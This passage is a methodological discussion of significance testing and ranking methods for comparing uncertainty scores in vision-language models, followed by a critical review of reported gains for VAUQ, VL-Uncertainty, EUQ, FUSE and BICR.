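Counting wins avoids both problems because it ignores the size of the differences. KLE beats P(true) on four of the six datasets, ties on one and loses on one. The sign test gives the probability of a count at least this lopsided if each method were equally likely to win on every dataset. With the tie left out, the probability that either method wins at least four of the five remaining datasets is 12/32, or about 0.38.

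The signed-rank test, which Demšar recommends for comparing two methods, takes some account of the size of the differences. It ranks them from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks separately for the datasets on which each method won. Here the five nonzero differences get ranks of 1.5, 1.5, 3, 4 and 5. The ranks add up to 11 for KLE's wins and 4 for P(true)'s, which is again far from significant. The lead of 0.18 gets rank 5 because it is the largest difference, and it would have received the same rank if it had been 0.05.

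Both tests need more datasets than most VLM studies have. If the methods are equally good, each of the N differences is as likely to be positive as negative, which gives 2^N equally likely patterns of signs. The most extreme result is that one method wins everywhere, and two of the patterns fit that description. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore

2/2^N.

With five datasets, the smallest possible two-sided p-value in the Wilcoxon signed-rank test is 0.0625, so a method that wins on all five still misses the usual 5% level, however large its margins. With four datasets, the number in Park and colleagues' suite, the minimum is 0.125. With six it is 0.031, but only if one method wins on all six. Demšar's worked example compares two versions of a decision-tree method on 14 datasets, where the rank sums are 93 and 12. With 14 datasets, the difference is significant at the 5%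 level if the smaller sum is 21 or less, so the better version can lose on a few datasets and the result can still be significant.

A paired t-test can give a p-value below 0.05 with five datasets because it assumes that the differences follow a normal distribution. Five values are too few to check this assumption. A single outlier like the 0.18 also inflates the estimated spread and can hide a consistent advantage.

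#### Mean ranks

With more than two methods, researchers often rank all of them on each dataset and average the ranks. For three of the scores that Seifi and colleagues tested, this gives:

| Question set | Token entropy | P(true) | KLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| MMMU | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| MM-Vet | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| FSVQA | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| MM-Vet, long answers | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 3 | 2 | 1 |
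| Mean rank | 2.17 | 2.25 | 1.58 |

The Friedman test checks whether the mean ranks R differ by more than chance would explain. For k methods and N datasets, *MARS* (2026), a paper on rank statistics, gives the formula as

χ² = 12N/(k(k + 1)) × [ΣR² − k(k + 1)²/4].

Here χ² is 1.58, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.45, so the ranks give no evidence that any of the three scores is better than the others. If the result had been significant, the usual next step would be the Nemenyi test. It counts two methods as different if their mean ranks are at least

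CD = q √(k(k + 1)/(6N))

apart, where q depends on the number of methods and is 2.34 for three at the 5% level. With six datasets, this critical difference is 1.35, and the largest gap in the table is 0.67. The same mean ranks would need to come from 25 datasets to reach significance. *MARS* notes that the Nemenyi test often misses real differences when there are few datasets, because it applies one threshold to all pairs at once.

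Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, raise the more serious objection that the result for methods A and B depends on which other methods are in the table. In one of their examples, A wins on ten datasets and B wins on the other ten by the same margin, so any test of these two alone finds no difference. Adding three more methods makes B's mean rank 1.5 places better than A's, and the difference is then significant under the mean-rank test.

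This can easily happen in a paper that proposes a new uncertainty score. Suppose the new score and an older one each win on half the datasets, and the paper also ranks three weaker variants of the new one. Where the older score wins, the new score comes second. Where the new score wins, its three variants may also beat the older score, which then comes fifth. The mean ranks are then 1.5 for the new score and 3 for the older one, although the two are equally good.

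The extra methods can also hide a real difference. Benavoli and colleagues simulated a case in which a sign test on two methods over 20 datasets detected the better one 94% of the time. With three much stronger methods added, the mean-ranks test detected it 4.6% of the time. They then compared two real classifiers on 54 datasets, each time alongside two others from a pool of five. Under the mean-ranks test, the difference between the original two was significant for seven of the ten possible choices of the others. The signed-rank test gave a p-value of 0.0002 every time, because it uses only the two classifiers being compared. They recommend testing pairs directly and correcting for the number of pairs, which is also sound advice for uncertainty scores.

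#### Elo ratings

Ielanskyi and colleagues suggested summarizing results with Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each combination of a model and a dataset is a game between two methods, and the one with the higher AUROC wins. The expected chance that A beats B is

1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the ratings. A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning and a lead of 400 points a 91% chance. If KLE and P(true) played only the six games above, with the tie counting half, KLE would have won 75% of them, for a lead of about 190 points.

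Unlike mean ranks, the ratings can compare two methods that were never tested on the same datasets, by using their results against other methods. This is useful because benchmark suites in this field rarely overlap. Rating a random score alongside the methods also shows how hard each group of tasks is.

However, Elo ratings, like mean ranks, count a win by 0.001 as much as a win by 0.2, and the comparison between two players depends on the other players. In the example with 20 datasets, A and B split their games against each other, but B gets a higher rating because it wins more often against the other three. The Elo procedure also replays randomly chosen games until the ratings settle, which can make them look precise. Replaying the same games adds no evidence, so an interval for the ratings has to come from resampling the datasets.

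### Separating the effects of dataset, model and method

Wins and ranks throw away a lot of information. An alternative is to describe every AUROC in the table as a sum:

AUROC = overall average + method + dataset + model + (method × dataset) + (method × model) + noise.

The method term is how much better or worse a method is on average. The dataset and model terms account for errors being easier to detect with some questions and some models. The method × dataset term allows a method to be especially good or bad on particular datasets.

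Wang and colleagues fitted a simple version to the AUROCs of nine VLMs on their three sources of unclear inputs (image, question or the fit between them). For the average of four sampling-based scores, the source accounted for 57% of the variation and the VLM for 25%. For semantic entropy alone, the source accounted for 33% and the VLM for 55%. All four shares have wide intervals because the table has only 27 entries.

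The method × dataset term matters most when choosing a method. In the Seifi study, token entropy trails P(true) by 0.04 on average over six datasets, but on individual datasets it ranges from 0.11 ahead to 0.16 behind. When this term is so much larger than the average difference, the average is a poor basis for recommending a method, and it is more useful to look for what distinguishes the datasets on which each method wins. Answer length is a good candidate here.

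### Results that are not independent

All the tests above treat each result as a separate piece of evidence. A study with five datasets and twelve models has 60 results for every method, but these results are not independent, because the models answered the same questions, often get the same ones wrong, and may come from the same developer. Testing all 60 at once would therefore treat related results as separate evidence.

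If the results of k models correlate at ρ, they carry as much information as

k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Twelve models with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two. The correlation for differences between methods may well be lower than for the AUROCs themselves, but it will seldom be zero.

Averaged over the six sets, KLE has a higher AUROC than P(true) on eight of the twelve models, a lower one on one, and ties on the other three. A sign test over models gives a p-value of 0.04, whereas the same test over question sets gave 0.38. Both calculations are correct, but the test over models only supports the claim that KLE would also lead on further models of this kind if they answered these same questions. Most of KLE's lead comes from MM-Vet, which all twelve models answered, so the test does not show whether KLE would lead on other questions, and adding more models would not change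 that.

Datasets can also depend on each other. Two of the six use the same MM-Vet photos and questions, so winning on all six is closer to five independent wins than to six.

Some methods also share components. Seifi and colleagues used the same language model to compare meanings in all the semantic scores they tested, and computed KLE from the same ten samples as semantic entropy. This makes the comparison between those two scores more precise. However, when several semantic scores do well on a dataset, this is weaker support for the whole family than it seems, because the quality of the shared language model affects them all.

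### Many methods and many metrics

The twelve methods in the Seifi study form 66 pairs. Testing every pair on three metrics would take 198 tests, and if all the methods were equally good, about ten would appear significant at the 5% level by chance.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Holm's version loses less power. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. With p-values of 0.004, 0.02 and 0.03, only the first is significant under Bonferroni, since the other two exceed 0.017. Holm's thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three are significant. For comparing all pairs of methods, *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* (García and Herrera, 2008) describes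 procedures with more power than the basic ones and a way to report p-values that already include the correction.

When each dataset is one observation, correcting for multiple comparisons quickly raises the number of datasets needed. A researcher who compares a new score with eight baselines needs the smallest p-value to be at most 0.05/8 ≈ 0.006. With the signed-rank test, this takes at least nine datasets, and with exactly nine the new score must win on every one. Fewer datasets are needed if the researcher names one main comparison and one metric in advance and labels everything else as exploratory.

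Choosing the best of several scores also tends to overstate its AUROC. If nine scores are equally good and each AUROC has a standard error of 0.028, the highest AUROC will be about 0.04 above the true value on average, or 0.03 if the AUROCs correlate at 0.5. To avoid this when reporting the best score for each model, Wang and colleagues picked the score on a random half of the questions, measured its AUROC on the other half, and averaged over 200 such splits. Picking the score on all the questions would have changed their values by at most 0.02, but the effect can be larger on a small set like LLaVA-Bench.

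### Better on these datasets, or on datasets like these

"Method A is better than method B" can mean that A would also win on new questions from the same datasets, or that A would win on other datasets of the same kind. The standard tests support only the first meaning, although abstracts usually suggest the second.

To test the narrower claim that one method is better on these particular datasets, the evaluator treats the questions as the sample. The evaluator resamples them within each dataset, uses the same draw for every method and model, and computes the weighted average each time. For a single model in the Seifi study, the equally weighted average AUROC over the six datasets has a standard error of about 0.016. If the AUROCs of two scores correlate at 0.5, their difference has the same standard error and a margin of error of about 0.03, which is about the size of KLE's lead over P(true).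 Averaging over twelve models makes the margin somewhat smaller, so KLE is probably better on these six datasets, though confirming it would take more questions.

Testing the broader claim that KLE is better on such datasets in general means treating the six datasets as the sample. KLE's leads on them average 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.076, which gives a margin of error of 0.08. The data are therefore compatible with KLE being clearly better on average, or slightly worse. Its lead on a single new dataset is even less certain and could range from about −0.18 to +0.24. Both ranges assume that the differences are normally distributed, which the outlier makes doubtful, but a more careful method is unlikely to make them narrow.

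Adding questions to each dataset does little to strengthen the evidence for the broader claim. Suppose the true leads vary between datasets with a standard deviation of 0.07, and the limited number of questions adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.03 to each. The observed leads then have a standard deviation of 0.076. Unlimited questions would reduce this only to 0.07, whereas doubling the number of datasets reduces the margin of error of the average lead by about 30%. With the spread seen here, an average lead of 0.03 would need 28 datasets to be statistically significant.

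The broader claim, about "datasets like these", also requires the study to state a rule for choosing datasets, such as every public free-form VQA dataset with at least 200 questions. Without a rule, the phrase has no clear meaning, because researchers pick datasets that are well known, easy to run or suited to the method. They have to set the rule before seeing the results, because dropping even one or two datasets on which a method loses can make a mixed record look like a win on every dataset.

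The Seifi, Park, Azad and Xiao suites contain 23 datasets, close to the 28 in this calculation and enough for a serious attempt. But about a third of the 23 test mathematics, so a method that wins on most of them might mainly be good at detecting errors in mathematics.

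## Checking a claimed improvement: scores that use the image

A VLM can be confidently wrong because it lacks knowledge, as a text-only model can, or because it makes too little use of the image. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025), which introduced the ViLP dataset, describes two forms of the second problem. The model may answer from the question alone (a language prior) or miss an unusual detail in the image, such as spots on a zebra (a visual prior). Token probabilities can be high in both cases, so a score based only on them may miss the error.

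Park and colleagues report that token entropy's AUROC dropped by 40.9% on ViLP pictures that contradict common knowledge. The AUROC of EigenScore, which measures how widely the hidden states of sampled answers spread, dropped by 26.0%, and two other scores from text-only research also did much worse on these pictures. These percentages are evidently relative, since entropy's AUROC fell by about 0.35 in absolute terms.

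### Two ways to test for dependence on the image

Their remedy, VAUQ, measures how much the model's uncertainty grows when it loses the most relevant part of the image:

1. The model answers as usual, always taking the most likely token. The average entropy over the answer's tokens is H(image).
2. Attention weights control how much each token draws on every other token. The method adds up the weights from the answer's tokens to each image token over the middle layers.
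3. It blocks the K% of image tokens with the highest totals and recomputes the average entropy for the same answer. This is H(masked).
4. The score combines the two, with α as a weight:

score = H(image) − α × [H(masked) − H(image)].

Suppose two answers both have an entropy of 0.30, and α is 0.6. Masking raises the first answer's entropy to 0.90, so its score is 0.30 − 0.6 × 0.60 = −0.06. Masking raises the second answer's entropy only to 0.35, so its score is 0.30 − 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.27. The two answers have the same plain entropy, but VAUQ rates the second as less reliable because it hardly depends on the masked region.

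A model's answer can depend on the image and still be wrong about it. For example, a model that answers "stripes" because it recognizes a zebra is using the image, but the answer is wrong if that zebra has spots. A model can also know how many legs a spider has without looking at the image, and VAUQ makes that correct answer look less reliable.

*VL-Uncertainty* (Zhang, Zhang and Zheng, 2024) varies the input instead of hiding part of it. Wang and colleagues ran a version that blurs the image to five different degrees and uses a small language model to rephrase the question five times. The VLM answers each image-question pair once. The small model then groups the five answers by meaning, and the score is their semantic entropy.

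The reasoning is that harmless edits should not change an answer the model is sure of. But the VLM samples its answers at temperature 1, so they would vary somewhat even without edits. To find out how much of the variation the edits cause, an evaluator has to sample the same number of answers to the unedited input.

### What VAUQ's results support

Park and colleagues compared VAUQ with eight other scores. The table shows VAUQ's AUROC and, in brackets, its lead over the best of the eight in each case.

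| Model | ViLP | MM-Vet | VisualCoT | CVBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.770 (+0.133) | 0.815 (−0.008) | 0.778 (+0.027) | 0.732 (+0.021) |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.695 (+0.060) | 0.886 (+0.022) | 0.802 (+0.025) | 0.683 (+0.004) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.641 (+0.028) | 0.783 (+0.017) | 0.680 (+0.030) | 0.698 (+0.001) |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.652 (−0.022) | 0.758 (+0.001) | 0.772 (+0.027) | 0.747 (+0.010) |

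VAUQ comes first in 14 of 16 cases, but only the largest lead is clearly beyond chance. On the 600 ViLP questions, the margin of error for a difference between two AUROCs is about 0.07, even if they are uncorrelated. The leads on VisualCoT are encouraging because they are similar for all four models. However, each is only about as large as its margin of error, and all four models answered the same questions. Most of the leads on MM-Vet and CVBench are too small to interpret.

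The comparison puts VAUQ at a disadvantage in one respect, because the best of eight noisy results tends to be too high, and which competing score is strongest varies from case to case, with five different scores ranking first among them at least once. Averaged over all 16 cases, the AUROC is 0.74 for VAUQ, 0.69 for VL-Uncertainty and 0.67 for semantic entropy.

GPT-5 judged each free-form answer three times and the majority verdict was used, while CVBench answers were graded by exact match. Repeating the judgement removes some of GPT-5's random errors but not its systematic ones. All the scores were evaluated against the same correctness labels, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain a lead of 0.133, though they could matter for the small leads.

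#### How much the tuning helped

VAUQ has two main settings, the weight α and the share K of image tokens that are masked. Park and colleagues tuned both on held-out data, separately for each combination of model and dataset. The chosen values ranged from 0.1 to 2.0 for α and from 20% to 80% for K. VAUQ doesn't require training the model, but tuning it in this test required labelled answers from each dataset. A baseline like perplexity has no settings to tune.

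One of their checks suggests that the tuning matters only moderately. VAUQ's AUROC for LLaVA-1.5-7B on CVBench was 0.723 when its settings were chosen on MM-Vet and 0.732 when they were tuned on CVBench itself. The lower score is still above the best competing method's 0.711, but the lead shrinks by almost half, from 0.021 to 0.012.

#### The missing baseline

VAUQ is token entropy plus a correction, so plain token entropy is the natural baseline. The main tables include perplexity but not entropy. This omission matters most where α, the correction's weight, is only 0.1, as it is for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B on both MM-Vet and VisualCoT. In those cases, VAUQ is close to plain entropy unless masking changes the entropy greatly.

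We can reconstruct the comparison of entropy and VAUQ on ViLP by averaging each method's results for ordinary and contradictory pictures. The paper reports these results separately, and VAUQ's averages equal its results in the main tables.

| ViLP pictures | Entropy, LLaVA-1.5-7B | VAUQ, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Entropy, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VAUQ, Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.832 | 0.836 | 0.684 | 0.681 |
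| Contradictory | 0.484 | 0.704 | 0.445 | 0.601 |
| Average | 0.658 | 0.770 | 0.565 | 0.641 |

With LLaVA-1.5-7B, plain entropy would have beaten all eight published baselines, the best of which scored 0.637. Comparing VAUQ with entropy instead of that baseline reduces its lead from 0.133 to 0.112, which is still large. The whole improvement comes from the contradictory pictures, which make up half of this test. The benefit would be much smaller for a system whose users rarely send such pictures.

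In a test on VisualCoT, which marks the image region containing the evidence for each answer, AUROC depended on which region was masked. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, it was 0.733 with a random mask, 0.752 with the whole image removed, 0.778 with the attention-based mask and 0.786 with a mask over the marked evidence. The order was the same for the other two models. Attention therefore seems to find most of the relevant region, at least on this dataset.

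### Testing each score against a simpler version of itself

Wang and colleagues ran the comparisons that isolate what each method adds. They used VAUQ's ViLP settings without further tuning, and gave VL-Uncertainty and semantic entropy the same sampler, number of answers and model for comparing meanings. These are the AUROCs for separating unclear inputs from clean ones on Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Score | Poor image | Unclear question | Poor fit between them |
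|---|---|---|---|
| VAUQ | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Entropy without masking | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| VAUQ with a random mask | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| VL-Uncertainty | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy, same sampler | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Masking improved on plain entropy by about 0.02 here and by 0.015 to 0.034 on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Each comparison used at most 300 items, too few to be confident in any single gain of this size, but all six comparisons showed a gain. The attention-based mask also beat a random mask of equal size at nearly every combination of α and K that the researchers tried. VAUQ's mechanism thus appears to work, with a modest effect on this task.

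These results do not refute the larger gain on ViLP, because the task here is to detect unclear inputs rather than wrong answers. The same score can perform very differently on these two tasks. Park and colleagues tested SVAR, a score based on the total attention from the answer to the image, and found AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.62 for detecting errors by Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Wang and colleagues measured 0.83 for detecting poor images with the same score and model.

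VAUQ gets less support from the part of VLM-UQBench that involves errors, which tests whether a score rises most where an edit turns a right answer wrong. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the median correlation for image edits was 0.18 with VAUQ and 0.16 with unmasked entropy. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, both were close to zero, and for question edits VAUQ did slightly worse than unmasked entropy (0.02 against 0.06). This test still differs from Park and colleagues' test, which ranks right and wrong answers to unedited questions.

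VL-Uncertainty did no better than its control on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and did worse than the control on all three tasks with Gemini 3.8 Flash. This may be because blurring a clean photo makes it resemble the poor photos that the score is supposed to detect. On LLaVA-1.5-7B with a higher limit on answer length, however, VL-Uncertainty beat the control by about 0.01 on two of the three tasks.

Seifi and colleagues provide the better evidence on predicting wrong answers. Across twelve models and six question sets, they found that VL-Uncertainty and semantic entropy had the same average AUROC, 0.71, when both used ten answers. VL-Uncertainty did slightly worse on short answers and single sentences and slightly better on long answers. Zhang and colleagues had reported significant gains for VL-Uncertainty over strong baselines on ten models and four benchmarks. They measured how accurately answers were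 flagged at a given cutoff, so a well-chosen cutoff may have contributed to the difference.

Altering the image may still help when there are few samples. In the same study, with five samples each, VASE, which contrasts answers to the original image with answers to a noisy copy, averaged 0.71, and semantic entropy averaged 0.68.

### How the baseline's settings change a comparison

A new method can also look good because its baseline ran under poor settings. Seifi and colleagues computed token entropy both from their original answers at temperature 0.1, where most of the signal is lost, and from a second run at temperature 1:

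| Answers | Maximum entropy, 0.1 | Maximum entropy, 1 | Mean entropy, 0.1 | Mean entropy, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| One sentence | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Long | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

On short answers, changing the temperature alone shifts the AUROC of maximum entropy by 0.13, as much as VAUQ's largest lead. A new score with an AUROC of 0.70 would beat maximum entropy by 0.08 at one temperature and lose to it by 0.05 at the other. On long answers, the temperature has little effect, so it cannot explain a weak result.

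For one-token answers, such as an option number, the evaluator can use the better setting without a second run by recomputing the entropy at temperature 1 from the first run. This works because the probabilities for the first token do not depend on what the model samples. For longer answers, the evaluator can do the same at each position of the original answer, but the resulting score differs slightly from the one in the table.

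Sampling-based baselines are just as sensitive. In Wang and colleagues' main run on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, semantic entropy detected poor images with an AUROC of 0.85, using ten answers at temperature 0.7. In the control run for VL-Uncertainty, it reached 0.65 with five answers at temperature 1. Several other settings also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to any single setting. Comparing VL-Uncertainty's 0.61 with 0.85 instead of the control run's 0.65 would make the edits look far more harmful than they are.

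Some of the methods compared with VAUQ may have been at a similar disadvantage. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.60 on Park and colleagues' four main datasets, and EigenScore was about as weak. Both methods rely on differences between sampled answers, and the answers here may rarely have differed. On HallusionBench, a dataset of visual illusions and misleading images, semantic entropy reached 0.740 with the same model, and VAUQ scored only 0.003 higher.

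### Three more claims from 2026

EUQ, FUSE and BICR use the image less directly. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives EUQ's two scores, conflict and ignorance, from the vector that enters the model's output layer. *FUSE* (Zhang and Carlone, 2026) combines the ambiguity of the image and question with the spread of sampled answers. BICR (Khanmohammadi and colleagues) is a probe trained with blacked-out images.

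| Score | Models | Data for predicting wrong answers | Marking | Average AUROC | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUQ, conflict | 4 | POPE and R-Bench (objects and relations in images) | Word overlap | 0.761 | 0.742 |
| FUSE | 1 | VQAv2, OK-VQA, AdVQA | Exact match | 0.813 | 0.795 |
| BICR | 5 | Seven test sets, with 71% of questions from GQA and POPE | GPT-5-mini | 0.786 | 0.766 |

Each method's AUROC is about 0.02 higher than that of its best rival. The three studies use different models and marking rules, so we can't rank the methods against each other by AUROC.

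#### EUQ

EUQ treats each number in the final vector as evidence for or against each possible output. Conflict is high when strong evidence for an output coincides with strong evidence against it. Ignorance is

IG = Σ exp(−e),

where e is the total evidence against an output and the sum runs over all outputs. An output with no evidence against it adds 1, and one with opposing evidence of 3 adds 0.05. Both scores need only one run.

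The average lead on hallucination data does not hold for every model. Conflict beat every baseline on three models, by 0.003 to 0.028, but on InternVL2.5-8B it reached 0.611, while semantic entropy reached 0.775. The overall averages, 0.812 for conflict and 0.707 for the best rival, also cover jailbreaks, images altered to fool the model, and images unlike its training data. EUQ's leads are largest on the last two groups.

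Some of those results need checking. On the unfamiliar images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 27% of the time, and the reported AUROC and AUPR for ignorance are 0.997 and 0.701. At that accuracy, an AUROC that high implies an AUPR of at least about 0.96, whichever answers count as positive, so the two reported values cannot both come from the same ranking of the same answers.

#### FUSE

FUSE starts with an estimate m₀ of the uncertainty in the image and question, which has variance σ₀². It then updates this estimate with V, a measure of how widely n sampled answers spread:

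m = [m₀/σ₀² + n(V − a)/τ²] / [1/σ₀² + n²/τ²],

where a and τ² follow from n and the length of the answer vectors. The final score adds a multiple of the remaining standard deviation to m.

The most similar competing method, UMPIRE, also uses the weighted spread of sampled answers but has no separate term for the input. FUSE scores higher than UMPIRE by 0.021 on VQAv2, 0.011 on OK-VQA and 0.023 on AdVQA. Most of this gain presumably comes from something other than the input term, because the formula gives that term very little weight unless the fitted σ₀ is tiny. With the study's 50 answers and vectors of 5,120 numbers, τ² is about 0.02, so n²/τ² exceeds 100,000, while 1/σ₀² would be 4 if σ₀ were 0.5.

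#### BICR

During training, BICR's probe receives the VLM's hidden state for each question twice, once with the real image and once with a black one. For questions the VLM answered correctly, an extra penalty applies if the confidence c does not fall enough without the image:

penalty = max(0, γ − [c(real) − c(black)]).

If γ is 0.2 and the confidences are 0.8 and 0.7, the penalty is 0.1. After training, the probe needs only the real image.

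With this penalty, the average AUROC was 0.786, a gain of 0.021 over the 0.766 reached by a separately tuned probe of the same design trained on correctness alone. Removing the penalty in the ablation produced a larger drop of 0.033, to 0.753, probably because the ablated versions kept settings that suited the full method. These AUROCs pool answers from all seven test sets, so they partly measure how well a probe distinguishes harder sets from easier ones.

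Wang and colleagues retrained BICR on 430 CLEVR questions instead of the original 20,000 from GQA and again tested it on unclear inputs. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it reached 0.90 for poor images, 0.89 for unclear questions and 0.54 for a poor fit between image and question. Without the black-image penalty, the results were 0.86, 0.87 and 0.51, so the penalty helped a little, but the ordinary probe accounted for most of the performance. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, both versions were close to chance.
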